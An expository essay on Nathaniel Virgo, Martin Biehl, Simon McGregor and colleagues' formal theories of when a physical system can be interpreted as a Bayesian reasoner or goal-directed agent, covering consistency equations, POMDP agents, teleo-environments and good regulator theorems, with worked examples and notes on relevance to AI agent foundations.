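# Nathaniel Virgo's formal work on agency and its relevance to AI agent foundations

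## Background: when internal states can be read as beliefs

Nathaniel Virgo works on artificial life, the field that studies living and lifelike systems by building them in software, in robots or in chemistry. Virgo's staff page at the Earth-Life Science Institute (ELSI) in Tokyo lists the origins of life, artificial life and mathematics as research fields; Virgo also has a post at the University of Hertfordshire in England. From November 2021 to July 2024, Virgo and Martin Biehl, of the Tokyo laboratory Cross Labs, led a project on what it means for a physical system to be an agent, described in ELSI's *Bayesian Agents in a Physical World*. They asked when an observer may interpret a system as learning about the world from the signals it exchanges with its surroundings, and as choosing its actions based on what it has learned. They started from the position that the observer has some freedom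 in this, but not complete freedom. Some systems can be interpreted this way, perhaps in several ways, and others cannot.

Researchers in agent foundations study the same question. Their field is theoretical research, linked to AI alignment, on what agents, goals and beliefs are and how to describe them mathematically. Finding out whether a trained AI system has goals requires an account of what counts as having them. The two lines of work now also overlap in their funding, since the British research agency ARIA lists a project by Biehl called "Combining Physical and Intentional Stance for Safe AI".

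### The intentional stance and as-if agency

The "intentional stance" in that title comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished three ways of predicting what a thing will do. In the physical stance, we work from its physical make-up. In the design stance, we work from what its maker built it to do. In the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and predict that it will do whatever such an agent would do. People routinely take the intentional stance when they play against a chess computer, predicting its moves by supposing that it wants to save its queen rather than by tracing its circuits.

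*AI Wellbeing* (2025) summarises Dennett's view as saying that being interpretable as having beliefs is enough for having them only when belief talk explains the system better than treating it as a physical system or an artifact does. Biehl and Virgo (2022) use a different test in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (a POMDP is a decision problem in which the agent cannot see the full state of the world). They suppose that the observer already knows the system's physical dynamics, which they admit is a strong assumption, and ask whether those dynamics are consistent with a description in terms of beliefs and goals. Their test does not compare how well different descriptions predict the system's behaviour.

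The question now has a definite mathematical answer, but a description can pass the test and still be pointless. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) acknowledge the same limitation in their own later framework. An observer can use that framework to tell which attributions are permissible, but not which are better or more natural, and they call this missing part crucial.

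Simon McGregor, of the University of Sussex, began the wider programme in papers of 2016 and 2017 on what he called as-if agency. He defines a system as an as-if agent, relative to some theory of rationality, when its effects on its surroundings are roughly the decisions that the theory would recommend for some choice of beliefs and preferences. This definition leaves open whether the system is "truly" an agent, which is an old dispute. Some computer scientists count thermostats and guided torpedoes as agents, while Hans Jonas and Fred Dretske, among others, held that a thermostat at most behaves like one. McGregor and colleagues reply that even if the sceptics are right, a theory should still explain in what sense a thermostat behaves as though it were an agent. They see similar disagreements in current debates about large language models.

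### Machines, maps and models

As-if agency at first concerned only outward behaviour. In *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners* (2021), Virgo, Biehl and McGregor asked when an observer can read a system's internal states as beliefs. They left out goals and actions, which the 2022 paper adds.

Their definitions need four ingredients. The physical one is a *machine*: a set of internal states x, a set of inputs s, and an update rule γ(x′ | x, s), which gives the probability that the machine moves to state x′ when it is in state x and receives input s. A deterministic machine is the special case in which only one x′ is possible. The definition is silent about where the inputs come from. (The paper works in the language of category theory, so as to cover continuous quantities too, but for finite sets ordinary probability is enough.)

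The observer supplies the other three, none of which needs a physical counterpart. The first is a set of hidden states h, which represent ways the outside world might be. The second is an *interpretation map* ψ, which assigns to each internal state x a probability distribution over hidden states; ψ(h | x) is the degree of belief in h that the observer attributes to the machine when it is in x. The third is an *attributed model* κ(h′, s | h), which gives the probability that a world in hidden state h moves to h′ and emits the input s as it does so.

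Anyone can assign beliefs to the states of a rock, so an interpretation also needs the beliefs to change in the right way when evidence comes in. Under Bayes' rule, the standard account of learning from evidence, a reasoner multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the evidence under that hypothesis, then rescales the results to add up to one, which gives the posterior. The observer uses the same map to attribute a belief to the machine's current state x and to the state it enters next. An interpretation is *consistent* if the belief at the next state is the posterior of the belief at the current state, given the input.

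For a deterministic machine with update function f, the *consistency equation* can be written out as follows:

ψ(h′ | f(x, s)) = [ Σₕ ψ(h | x) κ(h′, s | h) ] / p(s | x)

Here p(s | x) is the probability of the input s under the attributed beliefs, which is the numerator summed over all h′. The belief that the observer reads off after the machine takes its physical step (left) must equal the belief read off before the step and then updated by Bayes' rule (right). If the machine is random, this must hold for every next state it could reach.

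This covers one time step. For deterministic machines, Virgo and colleagues also prove that after any sequence of inputs to which the attributed beliefs gave nonzero probability, the belief at the machine's final state is the one a Bayesian would get by conditioning the initial belief on the whole sequence at once. This is filtering, the statistical task of tracking a hidden and possibly changing state from a stream of observations. If the hidden state never changes in the model, filtering reduces to ordinary inference about a fixed unknown.

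The equation leaves one case open by design. If p(s | x) is zero, the attributed belief rules the input out, and Bayes' rule does not determine an updated belief. The paper calls such an input "subjectively impossible" and allows the machine to respond to it in any way. In one example, the machine has three states, one for "don't know" and one for certainty in each of two possible hidden states. The model assumes that each input reveals the hidden state, so either input moves the machine from "don't know" to the matching certainty. Once the machine is certain, an input that contradicts that certainty may send it to any state, even at random, and the interpretation remains consistent. The paper treats this as the weakest assumption available and mentions stricter alternatives, such as leaving some states without an interpretation.

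### One counter, many beliefs

Another of the paper's examples is a machine that observes coin flips and stores a single whole number d, the count of heads minus the count of tails. All it does is add one to d for each heads and subtract one for each tails.

Suppose the observer attributes to it the model that the coin has a fixed bias, and that its chance of heads is either 3/4 or 1/4. Suppose also that d = 0 stands for even odds between the two. Each head is three times as likely from the heads-heavy coin as from the tails-heavy one, so each head multiplies the odds by three, and each tail divides them by three. The odds in favour of the heads-heavy coin are therefore 3^d, and the attributed belief in it is

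ψ(heads-heavy | d) = 3^d / (1 + 3^d).

(The formula printed in the paper has an error: its two probabilities add up to one half, and they change in the wrong direction as d increases.) At d = 2 the odds are nine to one, so the belief is 0.9. To check the consistency equation, note that the probability of heads on the next toss is then 0.9 × 3/4 + 0.1 × 1/4 = 0.7. After heads, the posterior is 0.675/0.7, or 27/28, which matches the corrected formula at d = 3.

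Now let the observer attribute a different pair of biases, 2/3 and 1/3. Each head now doubles the odds, so the odds are 2^d, and at d = 2 the belief in the heads-heavy coin is 0.8. The expected chance of heads on the next toss drops from 0.7 to 0.6. The paper includes the biases 3/4 and 1/4, but the second pair is only an illustration added here. The machine is the same counter in the same state, and both interpretations satisfy the consistency equation exactly, yet they attribute different beliefs and expectations to it. Any bias p between 1/2 and 1, paired with 1 − p, would also satisfy the equation. So would other starting odds. With the original biases, if d = 0 stands for odds of one to nine instead of even odds, then d = 2 means that the machine is undecided.

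The hypotheses can vary too. Virgo and colleagues describe a second machine that keeps separate counts of heads, i, and tails, j, both starting from one. In the textbook interpretation, it estimates an unknown bias between 0 and 1, and its belief is a Beta distribution, the usual choice for this problem. After three heads and a tail, the counts are 4 and 2, and the attributed estimate of the chance of heads is 2/3. But the difference i − j behaves exactly like d, so every interpretation of the simple counter also applies to this machine. The state (4, 2) can equally well be interpreted as 0.9 confidence that the coin is the one with a 3/4 chance of heads.

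Some machines have only a *trivial interpretation* under a given model, meaning that the belief does not depend on the state in any informative way. One example is a two-state machine that remembers only the last toss of a coin, when its states are read as beliefs about whether the coin's fixed bias is 3/4 or 1/4. A second head in a row leaves the machine in the same state, so the belief assigned to that state must stay the same when updated on a head. But a head triples the odds that the bias is 3/4, and tripling leaves odds unchanged only if they are zero or infinite. The machine would therefore have to be certain of the bias from the start, and a tail could not change that certainty, so both states carry the same belief. The same machine has an informative interpretation under a different model, in which the hidden state is the face that came up, drawn afresh at each toss. Each internal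 state then represents certainty about the latest face.

The update rule therefore excludes many interpretations, but many others remain consistent with it. One can in principle test whether an interpretation is consistent by measuring γ, but the internal dynamics alone don't determine which of the consistent interpretations to adopt. The 2021 paper leaves open whether wider facts might settle the choice, such as the intention of a device's designer or the history of selection behind an organism. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) are firmer in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, where they say that, to the extent that asking for the correct interpretation makes sense at all, the question concerns something outside the system.

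This result is uncomfortable for anyone who hopes to read an AI system's beliefs off its internals, because a full and accurate account of the mechanism would not settle whether the counter is 90 or 80 per cent sure.

### Consistent beliefs can be false

The consistency equation contains ψ, κ and γ, but not y, the state of the actual environment. An interpretation can therefore be consistent even if all the attributed beliefs are wrong.

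The counter shows how badly wrong the attributed beliefs can be. If its input is tosses of a fair coin, d wanders at random, and after 10,000 tosses its standard deviation is 100. At a typical value of d, the belief will be near-certainty that the coin is heads-heavy or that it is tails-heavy, although it is neither and every update was correct under the attributed model. If the input instead alternates strictly between heads and tails, the belief swings between 0.5 and 0.75 forever and never reflects the pattern, because the model treats the tosses as independent.

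Virgo and colleagues want this result because a system that reasons correctly in one setting may move to another where the same inferences fail, and they see no reason to say that it has stopped reasoning. Here they differ from the free energy principle, a body of theory associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston. On that theory, the internal states of a system suitably separated from its surroundings appear to perform approximate Bayesian inference about what lies outside. The 2021 paper finds counterparts of ψ and κ in the free energy literature, but there they come from the real environment. The theory assumes that the system and its surroundings together have a stationary distribution, a long-run statistical pattern that does not change. The model is the relation between inputs and actual external states in that pattern. The belief at an internal state x is a bell curve centred on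 the external state that typically goes with x.

Unlike that construction, Virgo's lets the model differ from the environment and doesn't require the observer to assume stationarity. As McGregor and colleagues note, the free energy approach tends to look for a single privileged belief for each state. Using the true environment as the model does remove much of the ambiguity in the coin example. If the counter only encounters coins of bias 2/3 and 1/3, this rule selects 0.8 as its belief. "Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners" (2021) suggests that an important idea behind the free energy principle may be that the best model is the one closest to the true environment. An observer can still add such a rule after applying the paper's own equation.

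The gap between this work and Friston's free energy principle may narrow. Biehl and Virgo mention that models independent of the environment have since appeared in a setting closer to Friston's. Nobody has yet written the free energy principle as a consistency equation, and in 2025 Virgo and colleagues still did not know whether their results have any precise relation to it.

### What a little noise does

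The most serious limit on these interpretations is that if a machine could randomly move to either of two states after an input that the attributed model allows, both states must carry the same belief. This follows from the consistency equation. If the machine is in state x and receives an input s with p(s | x) > 0, Bayes' rule fixes a single posterior, which both possible next states must carry.

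Now suppose the machine is so random that any state can follow any state under every input. The predicted probabilities of the inputs add up to one, so in each state x at least one input has positive probability, and under that input every state can come next. All states therefore carry the same belief, and the only consistent interpretations are trivial.

The size of the noise makes no difference. In the finite case, γ affects the condition only by determining which transitions are possible, and its actual value cancels out. A fault that occurs once in a trillion steps therefore has the same effect as one that occurs on every other step. The noise also doesn't have to be able to send the machine to every state in a single step. Suppose the coin counter very occasionally fails to register a head. From d, a head can then lead to d + 1 or leave the machine at d, so those two states must carry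 the same belief. Since this holds for every d, all the states must carry the same belief, even though any engineer would call the device an excellent counter.

Finite memory can cause a similar problem without any noise. Suppose the counter stops at 10 and at −10. At 10, another head leaves the state unchanged, so the belief assigned to that state must also stay the same after updating on a head. As with the two-state machine, this requires the belief to be certain, and every other state must then be certain too. No finite counter of this kind therefore has a non-trivial exact interpretation in terms of two fixed coins. The counter in the paper avoids this problem because it has infinitely many states.

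McGregor and colleagues describe the conditions for a consistent Bayesian interpretation as relatively weak. This is true if any interpretation counts, since every machine has a trivial one, but non-trivial interpretations require stronger conditions. Some noise is still compatible with them. Biehl and Virgo point out that the interpretation map may send many internal states to one belief, so noise that only moves the system among those states does no harm. In a digital computer, for example, thermal jitter leaves the stored bits unchanged, so one can apply the theory to the bits. It is less clear that brains or cells offer such a clean level of description, and even for the computer, it is an idealisation to assume that bits never flip.

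The natural remedy is to require only approximately correct updating. Virgo and colleagues suggested in 2021 that similar equations should exist for approximate Bayesian filtering, perhaps through the free energy principle. A year later, Biehl and Virgo placed approximate updating outside the scope of their definitions. No approximate version for probabilistic beliefs appears to have followed. *Bayesian updates from coalgebraic determinisation* (Baltieri and Virgo, July 2026) still covers exact filtering, which it derives from a general construction in automata theory.

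The closest thing to a relaxation drops probabilities altogether. In the 2025 paper on regulators, a belief is the set of hidden states that the system has not ruled out. The belief at the next state must contain everything that correct reasoning leaves open, but it may contain more, which the paper interprets as forgetting. *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) also uses beliefs about mere possibility, and the interpretation it constructs is about a kind of approximation of the modelled system. Neither paper provides a way to give the noisy counter informative beliefs. Forgetting lets a system know less than it could, but the system may never exclude something that its evidence leaves open. If this must hold for every state that a noisy machine might enter, and noise can lead to any state, then each state's belief has to include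 whatever any update from any state leaves open, so it rules out very little.

A probabilistic version would have to measure how far the belief at the next state is from the true posterior, and weight the errors by how often they occur, so that a fault once in a trillion steps counts for almost nothing. It would also need some guarantee that small errors do not accumulate over a long run of inputs. A tolerance would also allow interpretations that the exact equation excludes, so an observer would have even more of them to choose from.

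## Adding goals, and what behaviour can reveal about them

The coin counter has beliefs under an interpretation, but it has no goals and takes no actions. Virgo and collaborators have added goals in two ways. Biehl and Virgo still examine the machine's internal workings, and require its outputs to be the best ones given the beliefs attributed to it. McGregor, timorl and Virgo consider only how the system would act.

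### Machines that solve a decision problem

In a POMDP, the world has a hidden state h. At each step the decision-maker takes an action a and earns a reward r(h, a). The world then moves to a hidden state h′ and emits a sensor value s, with probability κ(h′, s | h, a). This κ is the attributed model from before, except that actions can now influence the world. The decision-maker sees s but not h, and tries to maximise the expected sum of future rewards, discounted by a factor β at each step.

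The standard solution has two parts. The decision-maker keeps a belief b about the hidden state, updated by Bayes' rule after each action and sensor value, and an optimal policy π* assigns an action to each belief. To find π*, one solves the Bellman equation

V(b) = maxₐ [ Σₕ b(h) r(h, a) + β Σₛ p(s | b, a) V(b′) ]

Here V(b) is the highest expected total reward from belief b onwards, and b′ is the posterior after action a and sensor value s. The best action may therefore bring little reward now if it leads to beliefs from which more can be obtained later.

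Biehl and Virgo apply this to a Moore machine whose output ω(x) depends on its internal state x. The machine solves a POMDP, under an interpretation map ψ, if it meets two conditions. Its attributed beliefs must update correctly, given the actions it takes. And in every state its output must be the optimal action for the belief at that state:

ω(x) = π*(ψ(x))

They propose to call the machine and the POMDP together an agent, so part of the agent is the observer's description. Like the hidden states, the rewards need no physical counterpart, and the machine never observes them. The machine's beliefs and actions need only fit the attributed model, so the actions may be poor in the actual environment. The belief condition makes sense even for a machine with no outputs. An observer can consistently interpret such a machine as believing that it influences the hidden state, though those "actions"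 exist only in the interpretation.

To show that such machines exist, Biehl and Virgo build one from a problem that Edward Sondik solved in the 1970s. *An Improved Policy Iteration Algorithm for Partially Observable MDPs* (Hansen, 1997) describes it as a marketing problem. A company cannot observe whether consumers prefer its brand (h = 1) or not (h = 2), but it sees whether they buy (s = 1) or don't (s = 2). At each step it markets either a luxury version of its product (a = 1) or a standard one (a = 2). The machine's state x is a number between 0 and 1, which the observer interprets as the degree of belief that consumers prefer the brand. The machine outputs action 1 when x is below 0.1188 and action 2 otherwise.

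Suppose x = 1, so the machine is certain of the preference and outputs action 2. In the attributed model, the preference then survives with probability 0.5. Consumers who have it buy with probability 0.9, and the others buy with probability 0.4. A purchase with the preference intact has probability 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, and a purchase without it has probability 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20. After input 1, the posterior belief in the preference is therefore 0.45/(0.45 + 0.20) = 0.692.

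The machine itself only applies a formula. For input 1 and x of at least 0.1188, its next state is

x′ = 9/5 − 72/(5x + 60)

At x = 1 this gives 1.8 − 72/65, which is also 0.692. The match holds across the whole range, because both the formula and Bayes' rule simplify to (9x + 36)/(5x + 60). If the consumers don't buy, x falls from 1 to 0.143, and the machine keeps to action 2. A second failure to buy takes x to 0.105, below the threshold, and the output switches to action 1. For the optimality of this policy, Biehl and Virgo rely on Sondik's proof. (Sondik's paper concerns costs, and the payoffs that Biehl and Virgo print as rewards fit the policy only if one reads them as costs.)

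### Goals attributed from behaviour alone

To apply this definition, an observer must know the machine's internal dynamics. McGregor and colleagues ask what one can say without knowing them. They imagine a theorist studying a robot that somebody else built for an unknown purpose. The theorist knows the robot's policy π, which gives the probability of each action after any sequence of inputs. This is far more than a record of past behaviour, since it covers inputs the robot may never receive.

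The theorist then posits a teleo-environment ε, an imagined environment that takes in the robot's actions and outputs sensor values, plus a second signal indicating success or no success at each step. The attributed goal is to succeed at least once. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, define the success probability S(π, ε) as the sum, over all time steps, of the probability that the first success comes at that step. A policy is optimal for ε if no other policy has a higher success probability. If the system's policy is optimal for ε, the theorist may attribute ε to the system as its beliefs and goal.

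This goal is simpler than a sum of rewards. In *The Physical Mandate for Belief-Goal Psychology*, McGregor and Chrisley (2020) had already used goals, meaning specific outcomes that a system can attain, rather than desires, because this simplified their argument. In the 2025 framework the system doesn't receive the success signal, so it may keep trying after it has succeeded.

A teleo-environment combines beliefs and a goal in one object, and behaviour alone is not enough to separate them. A robot that turns left at a junction may want an apple and believe it is on the left, or may want to avoid the apple and believe it is on the right. Inverse reinforcement learning, the machine-learning problem of inferring a reward function from behaviour, usually avoids this ambiguity by taking the environment as known, but many reward functions still fit the same behaviour. McGregor and colleagues let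 the environment vary too, and they expect their version to be computationally infeasible to solve in practice. They study which attributions of beliefs and goals are possible, without trying to compute them for real systems.

### Acting as if success has not yet come

If a theorist attributes ε to a system now, then one step later the theorist may attribute to it ε updated by Bayes' rule on the latest action and sensor value. The update must also assume that success has not happened, even though the system has no evidence of that.

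McGregor and colleagues explain why with an example in which an agent's goal is to succeed at least once. On the first step, it succeeds with probability 0.9 and enters environment X; otherwise it fails and enters environment Y. It cannot sense which environment it is in. To succeed on the second step, it must take action A in X or action B in Y. For simplicity, assume the right action always works. Ordinary Bayesian updating gives a belief of 0.9 in X, so an agent that cared only about future success would choose A. But an agent in X has already met its goal, so its second action matters only in Y. A therefore gives at least one success with probability 0.9, while B gives it with probability 1. The optimal agent takes B, as if it were certain of being in Y, the less likely environment.

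The general result follows from splitting the success probability into two parts:

S(π, ε) = P(success now) + Σ P(s, a, no success now) × S(π′, ε′)

The sum runs over all pairs of sensor value and action. For each pair, π′ is the policy from the next step onwards, and ε′ is the teleo-environment conditioned on s, a and no success. Later behaviour affects the total only through the terms in which success has not yet happened. If some other continuation did better than π′ in ε′, replacing π′ with it after that pair would raise the total, so π would not have been optimal. Hence π′ is optimal for ε′. McGregor and colleagues call this way of updating *value-laden filtering*, because the beliefs attributed to the agent depend partly on the goal attributed to it.

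An outside theorist who shared the agent's model and saw the same signals would still give X a probability of 0.9. The theorist can restore ordinary updating by attributing a different goal to the agent. Any ε has a truncated version in which success can occur only once, after which the environment carries on as before but never signals success again. Every policy has the same probability of success in the truncated version as in the original. Under the truncated version, the agent in the example correctly believes that it is probably in X, and takes B because it has nothing left to gain in X. Its behaviour cannot show whether it is sure of Y or thinks X is likely but no longer cares about it.

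The theorem guarantees that the updated teleo-environment makes π′ optimal, but many others will too, so the theorem does not single out the updated attribution as the agent's new belief.

### Every deterministic policy has a goal

Optimality alone is a weak condition. In an environment where success never comes, every policy has success probability zero, so every policy is optimal. Any system can therefore have a trivial goal of this kind. McGregor and colleagues also consider a stronger condition. A teleo-environment *specifies* a policy if that policy is the only optimal one. Anyone who knew the attributed beliefs and goal could then work out exactly what the system would do.

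Their specification theorem states that a policy is uniquely optimal for some teleo-environment exactly when it is deterministic.

One direction follows from averaging. A random policy is a mixture of other policies. For example, a robot that tosses a fair coin to decide its first turn is an equal mixture of one that goes left and one that goes right. A mixture's success probability is the weighted average of its parts' success probabilities, so at least one part must do at least as well as the mixture. A random policy therefore can't be the only optimal one.

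For the other direction, McGregor and colleagues construct a testing environment around any deterministic policy π. It emits random sensor values and gives success with probability 3/4 at each step, as long as the system acts as π would. After any deviation, success is impossible. A system that follows π eventually succeeds with probability 1. A system that might deviate has some chance of doing so before its first success, in which case it never succeeds. The random sensor values ensure that every possible situation gets tested. The success probability doesn't have to be 3/4, but it must be less than 1, because a system that was certain to succeed on the first step could do anything afterwards.

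The unique optimal policy π can be only slightly better than the alternatives. For example, a system with two possible sensor values might have a policy that differs from π only in its eleventh action, and only after one particular sequence of ten inputs. It fails only if that sequence occurs (probability 1 in 2¹⁰) and none of the first eleven steps brings success (1 in 4¹¹). The chance of both is about one in four billion. If the theorist allowed even a small margin of error in what counts as optimal, π would no longer be the only policy that qualifies.

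McGregor and colleagues describe the theorem as "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'". It counts against the idea that agents behave in some distinctive way that would let an observer test for agency by watching. Laurent Orseau and colleagues had proposed a test of this sort in 2018. Even a switch that is stuck at 0 is uniquely optimal for an environment that punishes a 1. If having a goal means being specified by one, then the systems with goals are just the deterministic ones, which include clocks and stuck switches.

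The problem remains even when we look inside the system, because a similar construction works for Biehl and Virgo's definition if the machine updates deterministically. Let the attributed hidden state be a copy of the machine's own state that changes by the same rule, while inputs arrive at random. Let the reward be 1 for the action the machine outputs in that state and 0 for any other. The machine's attributed beliefs are then certain and correctly updated, and its output is always the only optimal action. So every deterministic Moore machine solves some POMDP.

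The theorem treats all teleo-environments as equally good, so it doesn't rule out other ways of recognising agents. An observer may still prefer simple goals to contrived ones, or exclude environments that no real system could be in. The theorem also doesn't cover evidence other than behaviour, such as how a system came to exist, which Zachary Kenton and colleagues use in their definition of an agent. McGregor and colleagues call the result mathematically unsurprising and present it as a challenge that behavioural tests have to meet.

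They also compare it, loosely, to the representation theorems of decision theory. For example, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if someone's preferences between gambles obey certain axioms, that person can be described as maximising expected utility, with utilities that are fixed except for the choice of zero point and unit. The choice of teleo-environment has no similar limit, and very different teleo-environments can specify the same policy. A robot that finds its way out of a maze may want to get out, or it may be trying to pass a test of its exact movements. The classical theorems also start from known preferences, while here the theorist has only behaviour.

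### When memory runs short

The results so far come from comparing a system with all possible policies, including ones that need unlimited memory. They change when McGregor and colleagues account for the limits of real systems by choosing a restricted class of policies and calling a policy optimal within the class if no other member does better.

Their main illustration adapts a puzzle from game theory, the absent-minded driver. A motorway has endless identical exits, and the driver needs to turn off at the second. The driver has no memory, so they can only choose one probability p of turning off, which applies at every exit. To succeed, the driver must continue once and then turn, which happens with probability (1 − p)p. This is highest at p = 1/2, where it equals 1/4. The two deterministic policies, always turning and never turning, always fail. Among memoryless policies, the only optimal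 one is therefore random, which cannot happen when all policies are available.

The driver's attributed beliefs also fail to update. Once the driver has passed the first exit, turning now brings success in the updated teleo-environment. A memoryless policy that turns with probability 0.99 would nearly always succeed there, but the driver still turns only half the time, so the policy that was optimal for the original problem is not optimal for the updated one. The splicing argument fails here because "continue first, then turn" requires memory, which puts the spliced policy outside the class.

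This can also happen when the system has memory and its best policy is not random. McGregor and colleagues show this with a deterministic example that works for any fixed number n of memory states. The system must first take a special action and from then on repeat whichever of n inputs it last received. Copying all n inputs takes all n memory states, which leaves none for the special action. The best the system can do is give up copying the least valuable input and use that state for the special action. After the first step, it would do better to copy every input, but it can't switch to doing so.

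The theorem on value-laden filtering holds if the class is *closed under splicing*, meaning that a system which can follow either of two policies can also switch from one to the other partway through. This condition is sufficient but not necessary. Classes defined by a fixed number of memory states do not satisfy it when there is more than one action, which is awkward for applications because every physical computer has finite memory. A theorist can still attribute a goal to such a system at the start, but may find that the correctly updated goal no longer fits its behaviour.

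### Which attribution to prefer

Dennett requires the intentional stance to be more productive than a physical description, which is a stronger condition than consistency. *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, a summary of Dennett's view for readers in AI safety, concludes that people should stop debating whether a system will "be an agent" and instead ask how much sense it makes to consider it one, given what they know. The teleo-environment framework cannot yet answer this question because it does not rank the attributions it permits.

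Explaining a system's behaviour by the testing environment amounts to saying that the system believes it must act exactly as it does or lose all hope of success. McGregor and colleagues suspect that such an explanation will rarely if ever be fruitful. One reason is its length. With two sensor values, a deterministic policy for ten steps is a table of 1,023 actions, one for each sequence of inputs the system may have received so far. The theorist has to write out the same table to describe the testing environment, so attributing the goal saves no work and predicts nothing new. By contrast, "it wants to leave the maze", together with a map, might generate most of the table in a few lines and also predict what the robot will do in another maze.

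*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that whether a system is an agent depends on the observer's frame of reference. It suggests that one could formalise Dennett's stance as a rule for choosing frames by their predictive or explanatory power. Such a rule would rank the maze above the testing environment, but it would need a measure of simplicity or predictive success, which neither the POMDP definition nor the teleo-environment framework contains.

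McGregor and colleagues suspect that the answer lies in bounded rationality, though they say they have only made a start on it. The idea has some appeal because it lets a theorist explain mistakes as most people would. If a chess player overlooks a checkmate, the theorist can say that the player wanted to win and didn't see the mate. A theorist who insisted on unrestricted optimality would have to invent a false belief about the rules, or a wish to lose, that made the blunder the best move.

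However, the theorist also chooses the restricted class, and the definitions permit any set of policies. If the class contains only the system's own policy, that policy is uniquely optimal for every goal. Bounded rationality can narrow down the attributions only if something independent of the attributed goal fixes the class, such as a measurement of how much memory the system has.

The formalism also leaves out part of what a theorist would want to know about those limits. McGregor and colleagues point out that someone can believe that a jar holds seven biscuits without believing that the square of the number of biscuits is 49, although both beliefs describe the same state of the jar. A teleo-environment cannot distinguish the two beliefs, because it represents only what the world is like, not how the system represents it. McGregor and colleagues think that how the system represents the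 world matters for explaining when an agent hesitates or makes mistakes, and that modelling this would require substantial new mathematics.

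## Whether successful regulation requires a model

The interpretations that Virgo and collaborators study allow a system to do badly in its actual environment. An older line of thought claims that a system can't do well without a model of what it controls. The best-known statement of this claim comes from cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) announced a theorem that anyone designing a regulator, a system that keeps certain conditions within a desired range, must build a model. They inferred that a brain must form models of its environment to the extent that it succeeds in keeping its owner alive.

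They proved something much weaker. Two attempts to rescue the idea have followed. John Wentworth, who works on agent foundations, looked for extra conditions that force a regulator to store a model. Virgo, Biehl, Baltieri and Capucci redefined what it means for a regulator to have a model.

### What Conant and Ashby proved

In their setup, a system is in state y with some fixed probability, and the regulator responds with action a with probability p(a | y). The state and action together determine an outcome z. Regulation succeeds if the entropy of z is as low as possible. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is, and is zero if one outcome is certain and one bit if there are two equally likely outcomes.

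The proof uses a lemma that, in any given state, an optimal regulator randomises only between actions that lead to the same outcome. Suppose that in some state a regulator sometimes takes an action leading to z₁ and sometimes one leading to z₂. Shifting probability towards whichever outcome is more likely overall makes the distribution more uneven, which lowers the entropy, so the original regulator was not optimal. (If both outcomes start at 0.5, moving to 0.6 and 0.4 lowers the entropy from 1 bit to 0.97.) Any randomness that remains in an optimal regulator has no effect on the outcome, and removing it leaves a regulator whose action is a function of the state, a = h(y). Conant and Ashby call such a regulator a model of the system. They concede that other regulators may do equally well, but describe those as unnecessarily complex.

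But h can be almost anything. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) point out in *General agents contain world models* that it can be constant, so a regulator that does the same thing in every state counts as a model. Wentworth (2021) objects in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* that one that merely copies its input to its output would also count, however complicated the system. The proof also assumes that the regulator sees the whole state y, so it doesn't have to reconstruct any of y.

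### Wentworth's two versions

Wentworth first gives the regulator only an observation s, which may leave y uncertain, and replaces low entropy with high expected utility. For each s, the best action is the one that maximises

Σ_y p(y | s) U(a, y)

where U(a, y) is the utility of the outcome. The observation enters this sum only through the posterior p(y | s). Two observations with the same posterior therefore pose the same problem, and a regulator with no needless variation takes the same action in both cases. Its action is a function of the posterior.

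The regulator need not compute the posterior. Suppose a barometer reads low, middling or high, and that rain follows with probability 0.9, 0.6 or 0.1. Someone who wants an umbrella whenever rain is more likely than not can follow the rule "take it unless the reading is high". This rule is optimal and depends only on the posterior, but a person can follow it without knowing any of the probabilities.

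The second version closes this gap by having the regulator see s and store something about it in an internal state x before learning which task t it faces. It must then act on x and t alone. If the only task is deciding whether to take an umbrella, x can be the same for low and middling readings. But if t might also be a bet worth taking only when rain is at least 75 per cent likely, the best choice differs between the two readings, so x has to distinguish them.

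Wentworth concludes that x corresponds one to one with the posterior, given four conditions. The regulator must act optimally. Information must arrive in two stages. Storage must carry a penalty, so that x holds no more than optimal action requires. For any two different posteriors, there must be some task on which the best actions differ. This last condition ensures that x differs whenever the posteriors differ, and the storage penalty ensures that x is the same for observations that give the same posterior. Without the penalty, the regulator could store the raw barometer reading and do any calculation later.

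Wentworth was unsure whether the one-stage result also held for entropy. Under expected utility, the regulator can treat each observation separately, but entropy depends on all of them together. Even if the outcome is certain after each observation, the overall distribution is spread out when those outcomes differ. Harwood (2025), in *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*, shows that the result does hold for entropy. Suppose that after some s the regulator takes a₁ with probability q and a₂ otherwise. The overall distribution of outcomes is then a mixture, qP₁ + (1 − q)P₂, where Pᵢ is the distribution that would result from always taking aᵢ after s. The entropy of a mixture is at least the weighted average of the entropies of its parts, and it is higher unless the parts are identical, so randomising never helps. The same argument shows that a regulator gains nothing by responding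 differently to two observations with the same posterior.

Harwood also notes that the original theorem, Wentworth's one-stage version and this extension are all behavioural. They relate a regulator's inputs to its outputs, and any mechanism that produces the right responses satisfies them. They therefore don't address the agent-like structure problem in agent foundations, which asks whether a system that behaves like an agent must also have the internal structure of one. Wentworth's two-stage version also constrains what the regulator stores, but it doesn't specify how x encodes the posterior or what the regulator does with it.

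### Beliefs from a regulating set

Virgo and colleagues cite Wentworth's criticism and agree that the 1970 theorem does not prove the claim in its title. Their own theorem needs neither optimality nor simplicity. The agent is a deterministic Moore machine with output ω(x) in state x and update rule f(x, s). The environment is a function e: Y × A → Y × S that takes the current state y and an action a and returns the next state y′ and a sensor value s. (The paper prints A and S the other way round in places.) At each step the agent acts, the environment responds, and the agent updates its state using the sensor value.

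The observer chooses a *good set* G, containing the pairs (x, y) that count as satisfactory. G can restrict both x and y, so it covers an organism that regulates its own body temperature as well as a device that regulates a room's. Conant and Ashby considered using a set of good outcomes as their criterion before they settled on entropy. A *regulating set* R is a non-empty subset of G that the agent and environment together never leave once they are in it. The agent is a good regulator if such a set exists.

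From R the observer reads off a belief for each internal state, namely the set of environment states that can accompany it:

ψ(x) = { y : (x, y) is in R }

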